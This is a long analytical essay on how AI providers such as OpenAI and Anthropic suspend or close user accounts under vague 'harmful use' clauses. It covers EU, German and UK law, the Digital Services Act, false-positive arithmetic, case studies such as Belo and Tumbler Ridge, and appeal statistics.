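| Catch-all ground | Use that "could cause risk or harm" | The same |
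| How OpenAI decides | It must determine this "acting reasonably and objectively" | It must "determine" this |
| Notice of a cutoff for misconduct | Reasonable efforts to give advance notice of termination, with exceptions | No promise |
| Appeal | Through support | Through support |
| Limit on damages | No fixed cap for consumers | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Where disputes go | The user's local courts | Arbitration, with an exception for small claims |
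| Governing law | The law where the user lives | California law |

The words "reasonably and objectively" let a judge review OpenAI's decision, but they don't narrow the ground. If an apprentice locksmith asks how to open a common lock without a key, OpenAI could reasonably and objectively conclude that the answer "could" help a burglar. The words also don't apply to OpenAI's choice of penalty, so the apprentice would need another legal argument to show that closing the account was excessive.

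OpenAI promises to try to give notice before it terminates an account, so that the user can export their data. It can skip the notice if giving it would be inappropriate or unlawful, or if it reasonably believes that continued access would cause damage. It makes no such promise for suspensions.

OpenAI withdraws much of this protection from people who use a personal account for work. Under an addendum, any "commercial or business use" is subject to California law, the San Francisco courts and the usual damages cap. A freelance translator in Lyon with an ordinary subscription could therefore have to sue in San Francisco over a cutoff, even though someone who uses ChatGPT only to plan holidays could sue in Lyon. The translator might still rely on the words "reasonably and objectively", because nothing in the addendum conflicts with them.

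The European terms also refer consumers to the European Commission's Online Dispute Resolution platform, which the EU closed in July 2025. Consumers who want to settle a dispute outside court now have to approach a national dispute body directly.

### The European test for unfair terms

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 protects consumers against unfair terms they had no chance to negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. Courts in the EU apply this test to both free and paid online services. The directive doesn't protect people acting for their trade or profession.

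An annex to the directive lists terms that may be unfair. A court still has to examine each one in context, but several entries are close to common cutoff clauses:

- The supplier can end the contract "on a discretionary basis" when the consumer can't do the same, or can keep payment for services it hasn't yet supplied after ending the contract itself.
- The supplier can end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except where there are "serious grounds".
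- The supplier has the exclusive right to interpret the contract.
- The consumer must take disputes to certain kinds of arbitration instead of court.

OpenAI has a good answer to the entry on discretionary termination, because its users can also leave whenever they like. The entry on notice is harder for it to answer. Planning a bombing would be a serious ground for an immediate cutoff, but "could cause risk or harm" also covers a remote possibility of harm to someone's reputation, which probably would not be.

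A clause that applies "at our sole discretion" is more open to challenge under the entry on exclusive interpretation than OpenAI's European wording is. OpenAI promises in that wording to decide objectively, and so accepts that a judge may disagree with its decision.

The directive also requires plain, intelligible wording. When the meaning is in doubt, a court must choose the reading that favours the consumer, so it might decide that "risk" means a serious risk. This rule doesn't apply when a consumer organisation challenges a term on everyone's behalf, so the organisation can attack the widest reading. It doesn't have to wait until someone loses an account.

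An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court must disregard an unfair term and can't replace it with a milder version. A provider that drafts its catch-all too broadly therefore risks losing the whole clause. OpenAI's terms outside Europe, by contrast, provide that an invalid clause should be enforced as far as the law allows. Even without the catch-all, OpenAI could still cut off a user's access for breaching its usage policies.

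### Notice and a hearing in Germany

On 29 July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided two cases in which Facebook had removed users' hostile posts about migrants as hate speech and temporarily restricted their accounts. The court held that Facebook may ban speech that the criminal law allows, as long as it has an objective reason and doesn't act arbitrarily.

Facebook still lost, because its terms didn't guarantee users a fair procedure. The court held that the terms had to commit Facebook to telling users about a removed post, at least afterwards, and to warning them before it blocked their account. Facebook also had to commit to giving the reason, letting the user respond and then deciding again. It could skip the hearing before a block only in narrow cases defined in the terms. Because the terms lacked these commitments, the clauses on removing posts and blocking accounts were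 invalid under German law on standard terms.

OpenAI's European terms don't meet this standard. OpenAI promises advance notice only of termination, doesn't promise to give a reason, and invites the user to respond only after the cutoff. Its exception for cases where notice is "not appropriate" is also much less definite than the court required of Facebook.

A German court might be less strict with an AI provider than with Facebook. The Facebook rulings balanced the company's business freedom against users' freedom of expression, and freedom of expression may count for less in a private conversation. But German constitutional law also protects a user's interest in finding information, and someone who has paid for a year of service has a financial interest too.

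German law also tests standard terms between businesses for fairness, though less strictly. A Hamburg company whose contract with an AI provider is under German law could use similar arguments. If the contract specifies California law, as OpenAI's addendum does, the company will probably lose this protection.

### Which AI services the Digital Services Act covers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates "intermediary services", which carry or store other people's information. Unlike the rules on unfair terms, it protects businesses as well as consumers. Its main rules on cutoffs apply to different types of service:

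- Article 14 applies to every intermediary service. The provider must explain its restrictions in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language" and enforce them in a diligent, objective and proportionate way.
- Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If the provider suspends or ends an account because the user's information is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give a statement of reasons covering the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.
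- Article 20 applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also distribute users' information to the public. Except for small companies, they must let users complain about a cutoff for at least six months and can't leave the decision entirely to automated systems.

Article 14 could help the apprentice locksmith, because an immediate and permanent ban over one question about locks would be hard to defend as proportionate. Users could also cite it against undefined words such as "harmful", which are plain but ambiguous.

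It is less certain that Article 17 covers ChatGPT. The DSA defines search engines without placing them in any of its three categories of intermediary service. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries to personalise results. They point out that EU lawmakers rejected a separate category for search engines, but acknowledge that scholars haven't agreed on how to classify them. The case for classing ChatGPT as a hosting service is stronger than it is for an ordinary search engine, because ChatGPT keeps conversations that users can reopen and continue.

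Article 20 probably doesn't protect a person who only chats with ChatGPT, since the conversation isn't public. Someone who offers a custom GPT to other users has a better case, because OpenAI distributes it to the public. OpenAI seems to accept that it runs a platform to some extent, since it publishes a transparency report under Article 24(1). That article covers extra information from online platforms, such as the outcome of disputes settled outside court, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*.

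On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it both answers prompts and searches the web. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives ChatGPT search an average of 185.6 million monthly users for the six months to 30 September 2026, far above the threshold.

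The designation didn't settle how the law treats the rest of ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. The extra duties begin in January 2027, when OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to fundamental rights, and pay for independent audits. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

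These duties could lead OpenAI to examine how often it wrongly cuts people off, but they don't give individual users a new right of appeal. The general rules, which already applied to ChatGPT before the designation, matter more to them.

Other AI services may fall under different parts of the DSA. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* quotes a Commission source as saying the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is on X. An assistant that searches the web, such as Claude, may count as a search engine but be too small for designation. An API that only returns text to a company's own software is harder to fit into the DSA, because the provider may not be storing or distributing anything for the public.

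OpenAI changed its European terms, effective 15 February 2024, to explain suspensions and appeals more fully. The DSA began to apply to most services two days later. But OpenAI's *Transparency and Content Moderation* page says only that the company "may" notify users with details and reasons. Where Article 17 of the DSA applies, OpenAI must give reasons in almost every case, and the page's wording doesn't change that.

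A user who doesn't get them can complain to the national regulator, which for OpenAI is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, or claim compensation for any loss. Users of online platforms can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21, though its decisions don't bind the platform. Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* reports that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned the social media platform's decision in over three-quarters of its first 1,500 rulings. The centre also rules for users when a platform fails to send it the disputed content, so the platforms were not necessarily wrong that often. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that account suspensions are among the most common complaints. To use one of these bodies, a ChatGPT user would first have to show that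 the relevant part of the service is an online platform.

### The United Kingdom

English law limits contractual discretion through a duty named after *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). Renford Braganza, an engineer on a BP oil tanker, disappeared at sea. His contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in BP's opinion, he had died through his own wilful act, and BP decided that he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three votes to two. It held that a company with such discretion must act honestly and rationally, consider what is relevant and ignore what isn't. BP hadn't taken into account that such an unlikely and serious conclusion needed strong evidence.

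The same reasoning could help a user whom a provider accuses of something serious, such as making child abuse images, based on one automated alert. If the contract lets the provider decide whether the user broke the rules, the provider would have to consider the user's explanation and any signs that someone else took over the account. But judges don't overturn the company's decision just because they would have decided differently. OpenAI's promise to act "objectively" arguably gives UK users more protection than *Braganza* does.

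English courts have been reluctant to apply the duty to a plain right to end a contract. A provider that may terminate "for any reason" isn't judging whether the user did anything wrong, so there may be no decision for the court to review. A consumer can still challenge such a clause under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, whose unfairness test and list of suspect terms are much like those in the EU directive.

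The Online Safety Act 2023 also requires services on which users share content with each other to tell users that they can sue for breach of contract if the service breaks its own terms by suspending or banning them. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that these services include AI tools whose users can share what they make with other users. OpenAI accordingly tells UK residents in its European terms that they "may" have such a claim.

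The Act doesn't narrow the terms. If OpenAI reasonably finds that a use "could cause risk or harm", a cutoff complies with the contract and the user has no breach to sue over. A further duty, not to suspend users except as the terms allow, doesn't narrow the terms either, and it covers only services that Ofcom places in its top category.

OpenAI aims to finish reviewing UK users' appeals and complaints within 10 business days, or longer in complex cases, according to its *UK Online Safety Act* page. But it follows up on a complaint only if it needs more information or has something to add, so a user who hears nothing may not know whether the review is finished.

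## Applying an open-ended ground to an account

Suing a provider over a closed account usually costs more than the user could recover, so the provider usually makes the final decision through its own software and staff. A full decision has seven steps: an automated signal, human review, the choice of a clause, the choice of a measure, notice, an appeal and, if the appeal succeeds, restoration. A vague ground makes it easier to skip parts of this work, because a reviewer who doesn't have to say which rule the user broke can act without collecting the facts that would prove it.

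### The automated signal

Most cases start with software that scans what users type or upload, though some start with a complaint. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic says it uses both its own detection systems and reports from users.

Some signals are much stronger evidence than others. Hash matching compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images, so a match is strong evidence. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate whether new material belongs to the same category. Anthropic (2026) counted 12,614 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child exploitation reports, from hash matching in the first half of 2026. Another 2,018 came from a classifier used to find images that haven't been catalogued yet.

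A provider cannot keep fingerprints of every harmful conversation, so it depends heavily on classifiers to find "harmful" use. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. If the policy contains only the word "harmful", the labellers decide what it means, and the provider does not have to write their decisions down.

Users may learn of those decisions only when the software flags ordinary work. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes using Codex, the company's coding tool, to build an export feature for their own platform. The feature let logged-in users and administrators move account records between internal systems. About a day later, OpenAI sent an automated "Cyber Abuse" warning with little information the developer could act on. This is one user's unverified account, but the mistake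 is plausible because data thieves also export account records in bulk.

OpenAI acknowledges that a request alone may not show whether its user is doing anything wrong. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it placed a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating texts, modifying code or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context.

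### How many flagged users are innocent

Even a very accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people if misuse is rare. The following example is invented. A provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them misuse the service. Its detector catches 99% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else:

- True flags: 99% of 1,000 = 990
- False flags: 0.5% of 999,000 = 4,995
- Guilty share of flagged accounts: 990 ÷ (990 + 4,995) ≈ 17%

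If the provider closed every flagged account, about five out of six closures would be mistakes, because the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of nearly a million innocent users and correctly flags 99% of only a thousand guilty ones.

Suppose human reviewers clear 95% of the false flags and none of the true ones. About 250 innocent users remain alongside the 990 guilty ones, so the guilty share rises to 990 ÷ 1,240, or about 80%, and one closure in five is still wrong. If the reviewers are hurried and clear only half of the false flags, the guilty share is about 28%.

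A good tip can help more than a better detector, because the search then starts among people who are more likely to be guilty. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, after a tip from WhatsApp. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the group had used ChatGPT to create fake personas, write fraudulent messages, and record its workers' debts and fines. If the invented provider ran its detector on 1,000 accounts and half of them belonged to scammers, it would correctly flag 495 accounts and wrongly flag only two or three.

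### Why an undefined "harmful" leaves the error rate undefined

The invented example depends on knowing that exactly 1,000 accounts misuse the service. A provider that bans creating malware could estimate that number by checking a sample of accounts, but a provider that bans "harmful" use would first have to decide which uses are harmful.

Suppose another 20,000 of the million accounts are borderline. Their users write harsh reviews of small businesses, plan dangerous climbs or ask how locks work. The detector flags 2,000 of these accounts, and those flags are among the 4,995 counted as false in the example.

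| | Narrow reading of "harmful" | Broad reading of "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that misuse the service | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Misusers the detector flags | 990 | 2,990 |
| Share of misusers it catches | 99% | 14% |
| Guilty share of flagged accounts | 17% | 50% |

The software and the users are the same in both columns. The detector makes fewer false accusations under the broad reading but misses most of the misuse. A provider that hasn't chosen a reading can't say which column describes its system, and it could answer complaints about false accusations with figures from the broad reading and complaints about missed misuse with figures from the narrow one.

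As with Meta's mistakes under a rule against "deception", the error rate depends on whose judgment the provider counts as correct, so a better detector can't fix this problem.

### Human review

A vague ground for cutting off access lets the reviewer of a flagged account stop after checking whether the software detected what it was built to detect, without asking whether the user broke a rule. Answering that takes longer because the reviewer has to consider what the user was trying to do.

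On 18 April 2026 Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine company whose app handles international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, posted the notice on X, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes it. Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy, and that its team had reviewed them "to validate our system's findings".

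Anthropic didn't name a clause or describe any conduct. Molina said he had no idea which policy Belo had broken. Staff had lost access to their integrations and conversation histories, and Belo could appeal only by filling in a Google Form.

Mint reports that Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after Molina's first post went viral. Its Safeguards Team apologised for the inconvenience in an email to Belo and said it had investigated the appeal. Molina wrote that "apparently it was a false positive", but neither outlet reports an explanation from Anthropic of what had set off its systems.

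By Anthropic's own account, people had looked at the case before the company cut Belo off. Molina didn't know what the accusation was, so he could hardly have supplied decisive new evidence in the appeal. Anthropic therefore probably already had the facts it needed to decide correctly the first time.

The phrase "validate our system's findings" may explain what the reviewers missed. A payments company has legitimate reasons to ask about stolen cards, forged passports and money laundering, because it has to stop all three. It isn't public whether Belo's staff asked anything like this. But if they did, a reviewer who only confirmed that the prompts existed would have passed the case on. A reviewer who had to name the rule they broke would also have had to ask why a payments company wrote them.

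### Choosing a clause

A reviewer can test a decision to cut off an account by completing the sentence "This user did X, which breaks clause Y." This works when clause Y is specific. Most conduct doesn't break a ban on ransomware, for example, so a reviewer who has the wrong account is likely to notice that the sentence is false. The test doesn't work when clause Y covers anything that "could cause risk or harm", because the sentence is then true of almost any conduct.

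An internal label can cause the same problem. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who uses the name log4j. The Vietnamese news site CafeF describes the case in detail in *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan" chỉ vì làm việc này* (2026). In its email, OpenAI attributed the closure to violations related to "Cyber Abuse" without describing the activity, and included a button for appeals.

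About two days earlier, log4j had posted about gaining full control of their own Samsung television to find out what data it collected. They said they had never used OpenAI's tools to find or exploit security flaws, and had only reverse-engineered software (taken it apart to learn how it works) on their own machine. They said the closure cost them about $500. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the television had anything to do with the closure, and log4j didn't mention it in their post about the ban.

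OpenAI's side comes mainly from Tarun Gogineni, one of its engineers. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, he said on X that users shouldn't lose their accounts merely for reverse-engineering devices. He called the blocks largely accidental, the result of difficult decisions about where to draw safety boundaries, and said a fix was under way. He was talking about restrictions in Codex generally, so his comments don't show that OpenAI closed this account by mistake.

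The Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức reported that, as of 28 October, OpenAI hadn't confirmed which activity it had flagged. None of the three outlets reports that log4j got the account back. After the closure, log4j bought three more computers to run AI models at home.

OpenAI has also used the term "cyber abuse" for much clearer cases. It credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" with finding a user who built malware called ScopeCreep with ChatGPT's help. The user asked for one feature after another, and the finished program could avoid detection, steal login details and alert the attacker through the messaging app Telegram.

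The label alone can't show whether log4j's conduct resembled this or was only the kind of hobby Gogineni considers acceptable. If it was such a hobby, a reviewer required to cite a specific prohibition would have struggled to find one.

The uncertainty also affects people who still have their accounts. On 24 October another user asked OpenAI to publish guidance on whether people may analyse the software in their own devices and take control of those devices. The user wanted to know whether ordinary access was enough or the work required Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security defenders. CafeF had found no public reply when it published its article the next day.

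### Choosing a measure

The reviewer must next decide how much access to remove, from whom and for how long. A reviewer who has identified a specific violation can weigh it against the damage a cutoff would do. Because "harmful" covers both a cruel joke and a bomb plot, a reviewer who records only that word can't make this comparison. When the reviewer misjudges, people who did nothing wrong lose access. At Belo, for example, more than 60 people lost a tool they used for work, and nobody told the company whether the signals came from one of them or from all.

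OpenAI has milder measures than closing an account for some suspected cyber misuse. As of June 2026, its developer page *Cyber Safety* said OpenAI could send a request to an older, less capable model when automated monitors detected suspicious activity. OpenAI warned that legitimate work might set off the monitors and planned to check single requests rather than whole accounts in most cases.

In the invented example, the provider could move each of the 5,985 accounts to a weaker model as soon as the detector flagged it. The 4,995 innocent users would get worse answers until a reviewer cleared them, but they would keep their accounts and their work. Acting before a review is much easier to justify when the measure is this mild.

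A company that builds on OpenAI's models can limit how many of its users a cutoff affects by sending OpenAI a "safety identifier", a code that distinguishes one end user from another. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can then temporarily block one person from its most cyber-capable models, after human review and warnings. Without the codes, OpenAI may remove access for the whole organisation, and it does not promise on that page any human review or warnings first.

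These restrictions appear to last seven days, since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back "before the 7-day period ends". The time limit caps the harm from a mistake even if nobody corrects it, though a company with thousands of customers could still lose a great deal in a week.

### Notice

Anthropic's notice to Belo mentioned signals, and OpenAI's notice to log4j mentioned a category. In April 2026 Anthropic also suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, a platform for using AI agents through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours* quotes the suspension email, which referred to "suspicious signals" indicating a violation of the usage policy.

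Steinberger had to guess why he had lost access. He thought it was because of his work on a feature that would let OpenClaw keep running on Claude. That same week, Anthropic had announced that it was blocking third-party agent platforms because they strained its infrastructure. If he was right, the dispute was about how he connected to Claude and had little to do with harm. Anthropic reinstated him within hours and hasn't officially given a reason.

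A provider can write all three of these notices without knowing exactly what the user did. Apart from the "Cyber Abuse" label, it could send them unchanged to a malware developer, a payments company or a hobbyist. If a notice had to include the date of a conversation and the rule it broke, someone would have to look both up and would catch some mistakes before sending it. The law sometimes requires such reasons, but a provider can also give them as a final check on its own work. It can still withhold how the software found the conversation, so that people like ScopeCreep's developer don't learn what to avoid.

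An unexplained penalty can also drive careful users away. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK that restrictions like these were pushing him to invest in his own hardware and in other models. He has used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in his propane tank's gas monitor. OpenAI can't monitor or cut off such use.

### Appeal and restoration

On appeal, a user accused only of "suspicious signals" can do little more than describe their work in general terms and hope the description covers whatever the software flagged.

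According to Anthropic's help page on appeals, users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Users on Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans can also log in after a ban to export their data, which would prevent one of the losses Molina feared. But those plans are for individuals, and Belo lost the accounts of an entire organisation.

CafeF reports two users' very different accounts of appealing to OpenAI, neither of which it had verified. One received a standard rejection in less than an hour, while the other appealed several times and got the account back after about 20 minutes. A fast answer is welcome if the case is obvious, but an hour may not be long enough to study months of conversations. A vague ground lets the person hearing the appeal skip that study too, because a decision based on "harm" is hard to prove wrong.

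Belo and Steinberger both complained on X and regained access within a day. Molina credited X, joking that "Twitter is a service", while Anthropic told him that it had investigated his appeal. Both explanations could be true, since public attention may have led Anthropic to review the appeal sooner. The campaign site No AI Lockout points out that regaining access through public pressure doesn't prove an appeal system works, because most users have only the appeal form.

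If a provider restores access without establishing what went wrong, the same work could set off the same software again. One person who replied to Molina claimed that their companies had lost access twice without explanation, though NDTV gives no sign of having checked this.

Anthropic handled another group of mistaken bans more openly. It had tightened its safeguards against outside tools disguised as Claude Code, its coding tool. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, acknowledged on X that this had led Anthropic's abuse filters to ban some users automatically. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic was reversing those bans. It could recognise them as errors because the filters had a definite target, which was users who disguised another tool as Claude Code. If the target had been "harmful" use, Anthropic would have had to decide what that meant before it could identify which bans were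 mistaken.

### A broad cutoff that proved right

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user in British Columbia, Canada. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in and around the town of Tumbler Ridge, then committed suicide.

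OpenAI considered telling the police but decided against it, because the activity didn't seem to show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It therefore set a lower threshold for the ban than for a police report. If it had needed evidence of an imminent attack to close the account, it would by its own assessment have left the account open. A fairly broad ground allowed it to cut off someone who was dangerous.

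OpenAI reached that decision using both automated tools and human investigations, according to its statement in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. The article also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees debated what to do and some urged their managers to warn the authorities.

The ban didn't prevent the killings. The user had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the user's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would get better at detecting banned users who return and strengthen its procedures for contacting the police.

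The South Korean article *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정 and 정, 2026) reports seven lawsuits over the case by victims and their families in April, 30 more in September and a separate one by the government of British Columbia. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that managers chose only to close the account. OpenAI maintains that the conversations justified a ban but didn't meet its higher threshold for reporting them to the police. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised in April for not doing so. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable.

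One correct ban doesn't show how accurate the ground is. The public learned about this user because of the killings, whereas a crime novelist banned on the same ground would probably never make the news. Mass killers are also far rarer than the one misuser in a thousand assumed in the invented example, so nearly all bans for violent material would be wrong as predictions of murder. They may still be justified if the rule is about what people do with ChatGPT.

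### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals for bans, appeals and successful appeals, which it calls "overturns". The appeal and overturn figures below for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, which copied them from Anthropic's page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | Anthropic |
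| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | Anthropic; No AI Lockout |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | Anthropic |

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI had published no figures on closures like log4j's when CafeF reported on the case.

Between late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and its reversals about 25-fold. Automated accounts created in bulk might explain some of the increase in bans, but appeals stayed at about 3.5% of bans. That share should have fallen if nearly all the new bans had hit bots whose owners never appealed.

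The higher reversal rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it became more willing to admit them, or that one faulty filter caught thousands of people at once. The percentages are approximate because Anthropic may decide an appeal in a later period than the one in which the user filed it.

The earlier rates of 3% to 4% weren't proof of accuracy either. In the invented example, the provider closed 1,240 accounts after review, and 250 belonged to innocent users. Suppose 50 of those innocent users appeal, along with 400 guilty ones who have nothing to lose. If the provider recognises 20 of the innocent users and rejects everyone else, it reverses 20 of the 450 closures appealed, or 4.4%. It could then claim that it upheld more than 95% of the closures appealed, although about one in five of all its closures was wrong.

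A vague ground can lower the reversal rate further. Innocent users may not appeal if they can't tell what they would have to disprove, and those who do appeal may defend the wrong conversation. The reviewer can also uphold almost any decision by reading "harmful" broadly. The provider would then record few mistakes because its rule made them hard to recognise.

Anthropic's figures for early 2026 allow only a very rough estimate of how many people it wrongly banned. If it wrongly banned only the people whose appeals it granted, the number is 42,000. If users who never appealed were innocent as often as those who appealed, it is about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but Anthropic may also have rejected some appeals that it should have granted.

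The totals also combine bans under very different rules. They include accounts Anthropic closed because users signed up from an unsupported country, which takes little judgement to decide. If most of the 11.4 million bans were for this reason, even a high error rate under the vaguer rules would barely change the overall error rate.

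## Whether clearer rules would weaken safety enforcement

Vague grounds make mistaken cutoffs harder to recognise, but a provider might accept this drawback if open wording let it stop dangerous uses that a precise rule would miss. Whether the provider faces this trade-off depends on what clearer rules would reveal and on how much of the misuse it encounters is new.

### The case for open wording

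A provider usually bans a harm by name only after someone has thought of it, and people find new uses for AI models faster than companies revise their policies. In March 2025 Anthropic published its first threat report, which described abuse of Claude. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) cited that report in announcing a new section on attacks against computers and networks, effective 15 September. If Anthropic had needed that section before it could act, it would have had to leave attackers alone for about six months after the report.

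Precise rules also encourage people to look for gaps. Feldman and Smith (2013), in *Behavioral Equity*, point out that legal systems often use ambiguous standards and moral language, which make it harder to exploit loopholes in specific rules. If a provider banned sending more than 1,000 unsolicited messages a day from one account, a spammer could send 999 from each of ten accounts without breaking the rule. A ban on "spam" would cover him however many accounts he used. The provider could instead count messages across accounts, but the spammer would then look for another gap.

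Attackers may also learn from a detailed rule which signs to hide, and some adapt very quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it.

Short principles also have an advantage, since few people will study a long policy before using a chatbot. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* quotes OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix as saying the company wanted principles that were "both easy to remember and apply".

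Finally, a reviewer who has to find a rule that fits exactly may hesitate to ban a user when the danger is serious but hard to classify. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge user without evidence of an imminent attack, and a narrower rule might have left that account open.

### The case for clear rules

People can only avoid conduct they can identify, and a vague penalty often deters the wrong people. Suppose losing access to its AI model would cost a translation agency $50,000, and a court offers it $500 to translate some extremist leaflets. If the agency thinks there is a 2% chance that the provider will call this "harmful" and cut off its access, its expected loss of $1,000 exceeds the fee, so it turns down lawful and useful work. A scammer who can replace a closed account for $20 has an expected loss of only $18, even with a 90% chance of being caught. An exception for court translations would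 reassure the agency and would not affect the scammer.

Enforcers can make uncertainty worse by concentrating on the most flagrant violations. Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why* explains law professor Alex Raskolnikov's argument that, under this kind of enforcement, an imprecise legal standard makes a company's violation more likely to turn out to be flagrant, which raises the chance of a sanction. Raskolnikov concludes that companies are better off with bright-line rules. AI providers also have reason to look for the worst misuse first, so their business customers may face the same problem.

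Clear rules also help the provider's own staff treat similar accounts alike, as the history of social media moderation suggests.

Anthropic has acknowledged that its rules got in the way of lawful work. Until September 2025 it banned all lobbying and campaign content, and users complained that this limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic replaced the ban with narrower restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses and on targeting voters. But making a rule narrower can also make it vaguer. The old ban was too broad, but it was fairly clear. A volunteer writing a leaflet for a candidate could tell that the leaflet was forbidden, whereas now she may have to judge whether one of the leaflet's claims is deceptive.

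Anthropic's rewrite of its rules on law enforcement use is better evidence for clearer rules. The old rules had so many exceptions that it was sometimes hard to tell which uses were permitted. Anthropic said the rewrite didn't change what was allowed or prohibited. If so, the company made the rules easier to follow without giving up any power to enforce them.

### Prohibitions, detection methods and reasons

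People who worry that clarity helps attackers may have any of three disclosures in mind: what a provider prohibits, how it detects violations, or why it closed a user's account.

Publishing a prohibition usually gives attackers little help. The Russian group didn't need a policy to learn that Anthropic objects to malware, and a more exact definition wouldn't have helped it hide. For that, it needed to know what would trigger detection. A published rule does help someone who wants to stay just within it, as the spammer did. That is a problem when the conduct it permits is almost as harmful as the conduct it prohibits. Otherwise, the provider wants people to adjust their behaviour to the rule.

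Secrecy about detection is easier to justify than vagueness about the rules. A driver needs to know the speed limit but not where the police have parked. According to Columbia Law School, uncertainty about how often a regulator inspects, or how much it spends on enforcement, has no bearing on compliance. If the same is true of AI accounts, a provider can keep its detection methods secret with little harm to lawful users.

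A provider can also describe its process without revealing what triggers it. OpenAI says on its *Safety checks* page for developers that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The warning helps a malicious customer, who learns that OpenAI has noticed and may move elsewhere. It also helps an innocent company, which gets time to find the end user responsible and has much more to lose than the malicious customer.

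Giving reasons falls between the other two. Someone who opens many accounts and compares the reasons given for closing them might work out what the provider can detect. A notice limited to the rule and the date would reduce that risk, and the user already knows from the closure that the provider detected something.

Giving customers reasons for a cutoff can even improve safety, because the person who broke the rule may not be the customer. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole companies' API keys, the codes that give software access to an AI service, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a provider closed such an account and mentioned only "suspicious signals", the customer might spend days disputing the decision before discovering the theft.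 A notice that identified the key and the dates would let the customer start looking for the intruder at once.

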